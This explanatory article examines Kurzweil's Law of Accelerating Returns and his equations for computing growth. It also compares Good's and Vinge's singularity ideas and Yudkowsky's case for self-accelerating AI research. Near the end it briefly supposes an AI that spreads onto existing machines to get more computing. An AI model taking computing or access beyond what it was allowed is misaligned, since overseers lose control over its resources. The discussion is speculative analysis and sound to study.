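# The Law of Accelerating Returns and the compounding of computing speed and intelligence

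## What the Law of Accelerating Returns claims

The Law of Accelerating Returns is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that progress throughout the history of life and technology speeds up exponentially, because the products of each stage serve as tools for making the next. Computing is his main example. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand; later engineers designed new computers on workstations that worked out many of the details automatically. Kurzweil expects this process to lead, around 2045, to a technological singularity, a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow. A related, older idea is that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway rise in machine intelligence. Writers often treat the two ideas as one argument, though either could be true without the other.

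The law grew out of a business problem. Kurzweil had developed the first optical character recognition system that could read print in any typeface. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls noticing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when engineers can get them to work. He began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving so that he could design products for the conditions that would exist when they were released. In the 1990s he gathered data on a wider range of information technologies and developed the models into a theory.

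Kurzweil presented the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) broke it into a list of principles. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) added some detail for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors to name a law of their own. *The Singularity Is Near* developed the law at book length, and Kurzweil returned to it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

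The law's headline claim narrowed between 2001 and 2024. In 2001, it covered every evolutionary process, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. The one-sentence version from 2024 is that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. The 2024 book still includes the older cosmic story, but the shorter claim is much easier to test.

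### The parts of the law

The first item on Kurzweil's list is positive feedback. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which are used to create the next stage, so the process speeds up. His biological examples are DNA, which gave evolution a way to record its results, and the animal body plans of the Cambrian, which allowed organs such as the brain to develop quickly afterwards. His technological example is computer-aided design.

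Kurzweil infers from this feedback that the rate of progress rises exponentially, but feedback alone is not enough to support that inference. Better tools may only keep the pace steady if each improvement is harder to find than the last, while strong enough feedback can make growth faster than any exponential. He chooses exponential growth because he thinks the historical data show at least that much, and because it follows from a simple model of computing in which knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power.

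Kurzweil uses "returns" to mean the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of a process, and he claims that these also rise exponentially. He measures computing by price-performance, the number of calculations per second that 1,000 constant dollars will buy. He prefers this measure to Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because transistor counts leave out many of the ingenious ways designers use transistors, such as pipelining, caches and parallel processing.

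Anyone with old price lists can check price-performance, but there is no agreed way to measure the corresponding quantity for evolution at large, which is "order". Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose. He argues that ever-growing order is compatible with the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system does not fall, because evolution is an open system and draws its variety from the disorder around it. That seems right, but it only shows that order can keep growing and gives no reason to expect the growth to be exponential.

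A second feedback loop is economic. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, which raises its growth rate. Kurzweil points out that the computer industry was a handful of projects in the 1940s, but by 2005 its revenue was over a trillion dollars and its research budgets had grown accordingly. This loop supports the more ambitious half of the law, the claim that computing grows double exponentially. It also has the clearest limit, because spending on computers can outgrow the economy only until it makes up most of the economy.

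Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat integrated circuit. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the method nears its limit. A new paradigm then takes over and starts another S-curve, so the long-run exponential is a cascade of S-curves. In Kurzweil's example, engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes to get more computing for the money, until they could not shrink them further and still maintain a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. He counts five paradigms in computing up to 2001 (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits), and Moore's law describes only the fifth.

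The claim that a new paradigm will replace each maturing one is probably the least secure part of the law. Kurzweil argues that a maturing paradigm attracts investment in its replacement, but investment cannot guarantee that a replacement exists, and four successful transitions are a small sample on which to base a law. The claim is also hard to disprove, because a defender can always explain a stalled technology by saying that one paradigm has matured and the next is on its way. The fair test is the overall curve over a period longer than any single transition.

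A standard objection to Kurzweil's argument is that exponential trends end when resources run out, as they do for rabbits that reach a new habitat. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources. One is the order it has already built up, which keeps providing better tools, and the other is the chaos of its surroundings, which keeps providing new options. Edward Rothstein, in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), found this more startling than anything about computers in the 1999 book, because it makes the pace of change independent of any particular material or invention. He added the condition that somebody would have to be able to formalize it. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but he expects that limit to become an issue within a couple of centuries, not in this century.

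### Four kinds of growth

People use "exponential" loosely, and the dispute over the law depends on what kind of growth is meant. Every quantity in this table starts at 1.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2 billion | 6 |
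| 6 | 7 | 64 | about 9 million trillion | no finite value |

Linear growth adds a fixed amount at each step, while exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, so its doubling time stays constant. In the double exponential column, the number of doublings per step itself doubles, from one in the first step to two in the second and four in the third. The hyperbolic column follows the formula 6/(6 − t), where t is the step. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. It stays below the other columns until step 5, where it equals the linear column, and it has no finite value at step 6. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, which neither exponential nor double exponential growth has.

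When Kurzweil writes that the rate of change is itself accelerating, he is describing ordinary exponential growth, because a quantity that doubles every year also adds twice as much each year as it did the year before. In double exponential growth, the doubling time also shrinks. In 2001 Kurzweil reported that the doubling time for computing had fallen from three years to one over the twentieth century, and his data curved upward on a logarithmic graph, where plain exponential growth makes a straight line. In 2024 he gave a doubling time of about sixteen months and described the line on his graph as roughly straight. His figures still support the claim of exponential growth, but double exponential growth is no longer easy to see in them.

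Kurzweil's favourite illustration of plain doubling is the story of the inventor of chess. The emperor of China offers the inventor a reward, and he asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. He receives spoonfuls of rice, then bowls, then barrels. After 32 squares he has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the emperor begins to notice. After 64 squares the emperor owes him 18 million trillion grains. At ten grains to the square inch, growing that much rice would take fields with twice the surface area of the Earth.

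The early doublings go unnoticed because they are tiny beside what comes later, although in proportion every doubling is the same. Square 33 alone holds one grain more than the whole first half of the board. Kurzweil put computing in 2001 at slightly more than 32 doublings since the first programmable computers of the Second World War, which is to say at the point where the emperor starts to worry. (The double exponential column of the table reaches the number of grains on the last square in six steps.)

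Kurzweil calls the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve". The phrase can mislead, because an exponential curve has no such special point. If the vertical axis covers a larger range, the apparent knee moves to the right. The supposed knee is where the quantity becomes large enough to matter to a particular observer, so different observers may place it at different points.

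### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil uses the same arithmetic to explain why forecasters go wrong. He thinks most of them take the "intuitive linear" view, in which the next fifty years bring roughly as much change as fifty years at the present pace. He recommends the "historical exponential" view, in which the pace keeps rising. An exponential curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and recent years dominate people's memories, so even those who have watched the pace pick up tend to project the current pace forward.

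Kurzweil's example in *The Singularity Is Near* is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and the sceptics among them expected the whole job to take a century or more. But a factor of 10,000 is only about thirteen doublings, and the project finished within its planned fifteen years. He also warns against overestimating exponential growth. Investors in the Internet bubble of the late 1990s had noticed an exponential trend, but they paid prices that no reasonable rate of growth could justify.

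Kurzweil's best-known claim based on the exponential view is that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001. He assumes that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so by the end of the century it is 1,024 times what it was at the start. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate climbs smoothly instead, the total is nearer 14,800 years, so the published figure is a generous estimate. Both methods give the same result for his related claim that this century will see about a thousand times as much change as the last one.

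The weak point is the unit of progress. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year, and that the rate of "paradigm shift" across all of technology was doubling every decade. His figure of 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century comes from the paradigm-shift rate. He supports that rate with the shrinking gaps between milestones such as agriculture, printing and the Web, so it depends heavily on what one counts as a milestone.

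His point about short stretches also applies to people who expect too much growth. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so an observer in the middle of a boom can mistake a trend that is about to level off for one that will continue all century. Knowing that people think linearly does not help the observer distinguish the two curves.

### Three claims under one word

Kurzweil has rejected the literal reading of "singularity", in which progress becomes infinite, since at least 2001, when he wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In 2024 he calls the word a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so radical a shift with their present intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, gives the literal reading. It traces the name to the point at which a mathematical function breaks down, usually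 because it has shot off toward infinity, and identifies the function as the rate of progress. Kurzweil is right about the mathematics, since exponential and double exponential growth are finite at every date. But this also means that the shape of the curve does not single out 2045, so the date has to come from a judgement about how much machine intelligence amounts to a rupture in human history.

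Kurzweil's claim that change accelerates is one of three that go by the name. The second comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument depends on a machine crossing that threshold and on each improvement making the next one possible, not on a trend in past progress.

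The third claim is about prediction. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, whether through AI, computer networks, links between people and computers, or biology. He called this a point "where our old models must be discarded". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, said his fellow writers ran into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. He attributed this unpredictability to minds that are better than human ones in kind, not just faster. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He also noted that John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" as early as the 1950s, apparently with ordinary technological progress in mind, which is closer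 to Kurzweil's sense of the word than to Vinge's.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others. Computing could keep getting cheaper for decades without any machine becoming able to design its successor, and a single successful design could start Good's explosion even if most other technology had stalled. In an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools along these lines and observed that the modest versions of the claims support one another while the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI has to assume that Vinge is wrong, because the future beyond that point can be predicted, and that Good is wrong or at least too dramatic, because progress continues along the old curve instead of jumping.

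Kurzweil makes such forecasts. In 2001 he projected that one cent would buy the computing capacity of the whole human race around 2059, well after he expected machines to surpass people. He answers Vinge by arguing that human powers of abstraction, though limited, are enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he answers Good's side of the problem by treating the intelligence explosion as part of the same accelerating trend. He writes that his formula for continued acceleration predicts machines that redesign themselves faster and faster, and that these machines allow the acceleration to continue once humans can no longer keep up.

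Kurzweil and Yudkowsky agree that machines will take over the design work, but disagree about whether this will continue the existing trend or make it much steeper. The historical record alone cannot settle the question, because human engineers directed the work at human speed in all the years up to 2001 that Kurzweil's computing curve covers.

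## Kurzweil's equations for the growth of computing

Kurzweil turned the idea that computers help to design better computers into a small mathematical model. He published it in the 2001 essay and again, with corrections, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The model follows two quantities over time, t. V, for velocity, is computing power per unit of cost, and W is "world knowledge", by which Kurzweil means knowledge of how to design and build computers.

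### Computers that help to design computers

The first model has two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge increases. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that increases in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so the solution is

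W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. V is just c₁ times W, so it grows at the same rate. The doubling time is 0.693/(c₁c₂). If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, for example, computing power doubles about every two years, and it goes on doubling every two years for as long as the assumptions hold.

Growth in this model depends on the feedback, because nothing grows if c₂ is zero. But the feedback produces only a fixed doubling time, so Kurzweil needed something else in the model to match the shrinking doubling time in his data.

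### Where the second exponential comes from

The new ingredient is money. The second model adds N, the resources that the world spends on computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, which is the total amount of computing the world buys:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up that growth over time gives

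W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, and the 2005 appendix has it right. (W₀ is now just a constant. The knowledge at t = 0 is W₀ multiplied by exp(c₁c₂c₃/c₄).)

Computers improving computers produces the first exponential, but the second comes only from the assumption that spending grows exponentially. However spending changes over time, the logarithm of W in the model rises in proportion to the total spent so far. If spending is constant, the second model reduces to the first and the doubling time is fixed. If spending grows by the same amount each year, W grows as an exponential of t squared. W grows double exponentially only if spending grows exponentially.

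The economic feedback loop in Kurzweil's verbal version of the law would explain why budgets grow, but it is missing from the equations, because N depends on time and not on V. If N were proportional to V, dW/dt would be proportional to W². According to the appendix, the solution to such an equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but prints a different result:

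V = Ca(Cb^(Cc t))^(Cd t)

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc Cd t²). This is an exponential of t squared, although Kurzweil calls it a double exponential. Its percentage growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by a fixed percentage. The simplest case, 2^(t²), reaches about 69 billion at step 6, where the double exponential in the earlier table of growth types reaches about 9 million trillion. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of eight centuries of small-arms technology, lists the two as separate models and attributes only the double exponential to Kurzweil.

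The appendix also offers a derivation that does not need spending. Kurzweil suggests that knowledge has a network effect. He estimates that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n × log(n), because each member gains from a larger network but gains less than proportionally. Applying this to knowledge, he writes

dW/dt = W + W ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm. To solve this, let u = ln W, which turns the equation into du/dt = 1 + u. If W starts at 1, the solution is W = exp(e^t − 1). The appendix prints exp(e^t), which solves dW/dt = W ln W instead. The slip is harmless, since both are double exponentials.

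In this version, the acceleration does come from knowledge generating more knowledge. But Kurzweil chooses the extra term because the trends to date appear to have that form, so the term describes the acceleration in his data without explaining it. He also gives no argument that the rate at which existing knowledge generates new knowledge follows the same rule as the value of a network to its users.

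### The fitted formula

Kurzweil's published dates come from a curve that he fitted to twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power of zero, which gives 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11, or −5. A thousand dollars then bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. For 2000, the exponent of 10 is 6 × 3.4 − 11, or 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.5, so the exponent of 10 is about 16. For 2049, it is slightly over 26.

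Kurzweil equates 10^16 calculations per second with one human brain, and 10^26 with the ten billion brains of a future human race. On these figures, his formula predicts that $1,000 will buy one brain's worth of computing in 2023 and the whole race's worth in 2049. He also predicts that one brain's worth will cost a cent in 2037. A cent is a hundred-thousandth of $1,000, so the formula should give 10^21 calculations per second for $1,000 in that year, which it does.

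The curve is a fair summary of the data he reports. In 2001 Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years for 1910 to 1950 and two years for 1950 to 1966, and the curve gives averages of 2.8 and 2.0 years. The curve's doubling time is 1.2 years by 2000, a little longer than the one year in his text, and it keeps falling, to eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2049.

However, the curve does not fit the model that is supposed to explain it. In the second model, the percentage growth rate of computing is proportional to spending. In the fitted formula, that growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or 1.2 per cent a year, so spending would have to rise at the same rate. According to the appendix, spending on computation was about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Spending in 1945 would then have been roughly $480 billion, when by Kurzweil's account the industry was a handful of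 projects.

Actual spending grew far faster than that, so under the model the doubling time should have fallen from three years to far less than one. One could repair the model by making extra money much less effective. Suppose spending grew by 10 per cent a year. To match the fitted curve, the growth rate of computing would then have to be proportional to roughly the eighth root of spending, so that doubling the budget raised the growth rate by only about 9 per cent. Such steeply diminishing returns to money would make the model very different from Kurzweil's.

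### How much the dates depend on the curve

The next table keeps the formula's value for 2000 but changes the growth after that year. The middle column uses 10^19 calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for simulating a brain in detail.

| Growth after 2000 | 10^16 for $1,000 | 10^19 for $1,000 | 10^26 for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted double exponential | 2023 | 2032 | 2049 |
| Exponential of t squared | 2026 | 2037 | 2059 |
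| Fixed doubling time of 1.2 years | 2026 | 2038 | 2066 |
| Fixed doubling time of 2.5 years | 2055 | 2080 | 2138 |

The third row holds the growth rate at the formula's value for 2000. This barely changes the first date, because growth has little time to accelerate between 2000 and 2023, but it delays the last date by seventeen years. A fixed doubling time of 2.5 years, about the pace the formula gives for 1940, delays the first date by more than three decades and pushes the last into the next century.

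The second row is the type of curve that the 2001 essay printed by mistake, drawn through the formula's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000. Between those years, it stays within a factor of about 1.5 of Kurzweil's formula, a small difference on a graph that spans fourteen powers of ten. Yet it reaches 10^26 ten years later than the formula does. Twentieth-century data probably can't be used to distinguish the two curves, so the choice between them has to rest on theory, which is weak here.

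The evidence is better for the more modest claim that doubling times shrank. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tests six historical series covering storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. It rejects plain exponential growth in all six at statistically significant levels, but does not reject growth with falling doubling times. This supports Kurzweil, although an exponential of t squared also has falling doubling times.

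Others have described the acceleration as a series of steps. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), saw three growth curves, with doubling times of 7 years, then 2.3 years, then one year. The economist William Nordhaus found one major break in the trend, around the Second World War. If growth sped up only at particular changes of technology, forecasters have no reason to expect it to keep speeding up between them, and the fixed doubling times in the table are the natural ones to project.

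Kurzweil's own forecasts do not always agree with the formula either. For 2030, the formula gives about 3 × 10^18 calculations per second per $1,000, while the text of the 2001 essay gives about 2 × 10^19, the equivalent of a thousand human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* cites a passage of the 2005 book that gives only about 10^17 for the early 2030s, which the formula reaches in 2026. AI Impacts' reconstruction of how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 for the singularity starts from this lower figure, so that date appears not to depend on the formula.

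In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that his figures from 2000 onwards count "neural net connection calculations", which he expected to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary calculations. His formula gives a smooth curve with no jump at 2000, so it is unclear where this discount comes in. If the curve includes it, ordinary calculations would reach 10^16 per $1,000 around 2029 instead of 2023.

### Does knowledge come only from computing?

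In both models, knowledge comes only from computing power and the money that buys it, with no term for engineers. This is hard to accept for the early part of the record, since nobody used a machine that did one calculation a day to design relays. One could read V as a stand-in for the power of all the tools available to designers, but price-performance figures do not measure that.

Kurzweil's equations leave out people, and so also leave out another explanation for exponential growth. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same symbols, V and W, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), two years before Kurzweil's essay. He first considered a world in which a constant number of people, working without help from computers, add to knowledge (W) at a steady rate. He assumed that each addition multiplies computing speed (V), so that V = exp(W). With units chosen to remove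 the constants, W = t and V = exp(t), which is an ordinary Moore's law. Exponential growth alone is therefore not evidence that computers have been speeding up their own design.

Kurzweil also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so that ten times the computing yields ten times as many advances a year. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found much weaker returns in the five fields they examined: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in performance, but linear improvements required exponential increases in computing power. None of these fields is chip design, so the finding does not directly refute Kurzweil's equation. If the same relationship held for chip design, dW/dt would be proportional to the logarithm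 of V, and with V = c₁W knowledge would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

### Is power linear in knowledge?

In his appendix, Kurzweil calls the assumption V = c₁W conservative because the effects of innovations usually multiply rather than add. A better circuit technology, a more efficient way of wiring chips and a faster algorithm each raise speed by some factor. Ten independent innovations that each double the speed make a computer 1,024 times as fast, whereas ten that each add an amount equal to the original speed make it 11 times as fast.

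Moravec started with the multiplicative assumption for the same reason, but then judged it "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, so two improvements that each double speed may not quadruple it when combined. Searching through a growing stock of knowledge may also take more computation. The true relationship could be well below the multiplicative case, but neither man's argument shows that it is exactly linear.

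It matters because the two assumptions interact. Suppose that knowledge accumulates only with the logarithm of computing power, as the results of Thompson and colleagues might suggest, but that innovations multiply, so that V = exp(W). Then dW/dt is proportional to W, and knowledge grows exponentially. Computing power would grow double exponentially, as Kurzweil wanted, even with weak returns to computing and no contribution from spending. The linear assumption is therefore conservative only if the other equation is right. Nobody has an independent measure of W, so the two assumptions cannot be tested separately using the record of V alone.

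### How much computing is a brain?

The dates also depend on an estimate of the brain's capacity. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 2005 appendix uses 10^16, an estimate of what is needed to reproduce the function of every region of the brain. It also gives a figure of 10^19 for simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, assuming 100 transactions per second at each connection and 1,000 calculations per transaction.

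Kurzweil prefers the lower figure. In the 2001 essay he argues that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has little to do with processing information. If that complexity does matter to thought, the requirement rises a thousandfold.

Kurzweil maintains that even errors of several orders of magnitude move the dates by only a few years. His formula supports this, since going from 10^16 to 10^19 adds less than nine years. But the delay depends on how fast computing grows. The same thousandfold increase takes twelve years if the doubling time stays at 1.2 years, and twenty-five if it is 2.5 years.

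The formula predicts only when the hardware will be available. Kurzweil says that human-level intelligence also requires the right software. He expected engineers to get much of that software by scanning the brain and copying its design, but neither model has a term for this work.

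## When faster computers do the research

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's law if the researchers ran on the computers they were improving. In *Sites* (1996), a message to an online mailing list, he announced *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay on the question. He was seventeen at the time, and he kept revising the essay until at least May 2001, the date of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*.

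The essay opens by restating Moore's law in terms of work. Computing speed doubles every two years because engineers do two years of work, so faster researchers would double it sooner. The doubling period is therefore two subjective years, where a subjective year is the amount of thinking a human does in a year. Suppose AI systems match human researchers and take over the job. Their speed doubles after two years, so they do the next two subjective years of research in one calendar year, the two after that in six months, and so on.

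These times add up to a finite total:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half of the time left before the four-year mark. The tenth comes about a day and a half before the mark, and infinitely many more have to fit into the time that remains. Yudkowsky also worked out a calendar date, 2021, in a passage that Papworth (2005) quoted in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

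The sum has the researchers wait for a complete doubling before they move to faster machines. If they upgrade continuously, the argument becomes a pair of equations. Let y be the subjective years of research done so far, and s the speed of the computers relative to human thought:

s = 2^(y/2)

dy/dt = s

The equation for s is Moore's law in subjective time, and the equation for y makes subjective time pass at the speed of the computers. Together they give ds/dt = 0.35s², with the solution s = 1/(1 − t/2.9). Speed now reaches infinity after 2.9 years instead of four, following the same kind of hyperbola as in the earlier table of growth types. Moravec's 1999 paper also has a model of this form.

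The idea is older than either of them. Ray Solomonoff, one of the first theorists of AI, published a version in 1985. He supposed that AI could supply all the labour needed to keep Moore's law going, so that every doubling of speed halved the time to the next, as the Oxford University researcher Toby Ord summarises in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter calls this "Solomonoff's law" and considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity. He also notes that, if the argument is valid, Moore's law predicts its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown that people usually expect.

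The research accelerates only when measured by an outside clock. The researchers themselves still experience two years per doubling, as their human predecessors did. Hutter points out that if a virtual society and everything in it sped up uniformly, its members would not notice. People outside could follow events for a while by recording them and replaying them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. He therefore distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Over the four years of the sum, the researchers do more and more thinking per calendar year, but that thinking need not be any better than a human's, which was Vinge's point about the fast dog.

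### Thinking time and building time

The sum comes to four years only if each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last and thinking time is all that limits research. Any building or testing that faster computers can't speed up would make the total longer.

The assumption about building is the easiest to fix. Suppose that each round also needs three months to make and test the new machines, however fast the designers think. The rounds then take 2.25 years, 1.25 years, 0.75 years and so on, never dropping below three months. The table gives the total time in years. Its last column assumes, less generously, that building takes 18 months of the present two-year doubling time, leaving only six months of thinking to speed up.

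| Doublings | Human researchers | Thought only | Plus 3 months' building | 18 of the first 24 months are building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 16 |
| 20 | 40 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 31 |

With three months of building, ten doublings take about 6.5 years instead of four, and speed never becomes infinite. Growth settles into an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of three months, which is still a factor of sixteen every year, far beyond anything in the history of computing. In the last column, infinitely fast thought would only shorten the doubling time from 24 months to 18. So the practical force of the argument depends on how much of a round is thinking, which the halving series can't tell us.

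Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, offers a rough test of whether thinking or equipment limits research in a field. Most laboratories shut down overnight so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is the scarce resource there. In astronomy and particle physics, teams schedule every minute of apparatus time, so doubling the speed of the astronomers might just leave them waiting for telescopes. Theoretical mathematics is limited almost entirely by thought. The test is a good one, but it gives a mixed answer for computing, because chip factories run around the clock even though chip designers go home at night.

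Rising difficulty weakens the argument in another way. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much thought as the last, researchers who have just doubled their speed need three-quarters as long for the next doubling, and the series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … adds up to eight years. If each doubling takes twice as much thought, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and doublings continue at two-year intervals. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

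Yudkowsky thought the evidence on chips pointed to a factor below two. Intel's spending on research and factories had grown exponentially, but it took longer to double than the computing power of its chips did. This makes the thought-only series converge if extra speed is worth at least as much as extra staff and money. He argued that it is, because working time usually scales better than the number of workers. Later discoveries build on earlier ones, and Intel has never tried to release chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. But money spent on factories is harder to replace with fast thinking.

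### Using computers and running on them

Kurzweil counts computer-aided design as part of the feedback that drives his law. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that this feedback is weak. He compared it to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays another $500 and spends the extra income. The man has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his total still grows linearly. To get exponential growth, he has to keep reinvesting the payments.

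One can test for a strong loop by adding to the accumulated stock and seeing whether the growth rate responds. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from 1998, ten years out of date, and guessed that the doubling time might rise from 18 months to 19, while computers from 2018 might bring it down to 17. He then imagined researchers who run as software on their own chips, so that chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

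A commenter objected that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 hardware, because engineers have to simulate the design before they make it. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together, at negligible cost to the company. Neither had figures from Intel, so the dispute stayed unresolved. But even a much larger slowdown than Yudkowsky estimated would count against Kurzweil's first model, in which knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows about 100-fold in ten years, so in that model the engineers with the 1998 machines would learn at a hundredth of the normal rate.

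If Yudkowsky is roughly right, human thought produced most of the historical trend, and the loop Kurzweil describes had barely begun by 2008.

The 2008 post generalises the equation for the subjective-year argument. If R(y) is the computing speed that researchers reach after y subjective years, then dy/dt = R(y) converts their progress into calendar time, whatever the shape of the curve. If chips stopped improving for ten subjective years while somebody looked for a breakthrough, researchers running at 64 times human speed would get through that decade in about eight weeks. If robot hands and laboratory instruments limit the pace of research, one can replace R with their speed curve.

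Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and listed its assumptions, including fast sensors and manipulators and no physical limits. The economist Robin Hanson complained in the comments that the model left out standard items found in even the simplest growth models. He added that a loop in which each factor increases the next does not always produce accelerating growth. Both complaints are fair, since the equation has no term for factories or investment, and whether growth explodes depends entirely on R.

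### Is Moore's law a law about calendars?

When Yudkowsky first met Kurzweil, he asked about a graph on which computers reached the power of one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all along the same trend. He asked why the trend would not steepen once there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil said that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that progress might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving problems.

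Kurzweil gave this answer off the cuff, and Yudkowsky warns against treating it as his settled view. The answer would be right if each doubling took exactly twice as much thought as the last, but nothing in the historical record points to that exact ratio. Yudkowsky argues that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became so much harder to improve just when AIs took over the research.

In the debate, Hanson gives further reasons for extending the old curve. People can measure transistor counts and prices, but nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge". People can invent any number of such quantities, each with a different implication for the future. He prefers to forecast from past changes in growth rates, because people who reason about the inner workings of a novel case tend to be overconfident.

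Yudkowsky replied with an extreme case, a mind running a million times as fast as a human. It would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It is hard to believe that a society of such minds would need a year and a half of calendar time to design its next computer. This seems right about the design, which is enough to show that Moore's law depends on who does the work. It doesn't show how long manufacturing would take, and Hanson's suspicion of unmeasured quantities applies to any specific estimate of the acceleration.

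By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought Moore's law would play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more. He expected an AI that needed more computing power to spread onto existing machines instead of waiting for new ones, because a chip factory is a slow investment. The need for new sensors and manipulators might still hold the AI back, though he thought a capable AI would put most of its effort into whatever was holding it back. He now considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, including his essay on the singularity.

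The arithmetic still holds despite his change of mind. Any resource that researchers can use to produce more research, such as an algorithm that runs the same AI on half the hardware, can replace chip speed in the calculation.

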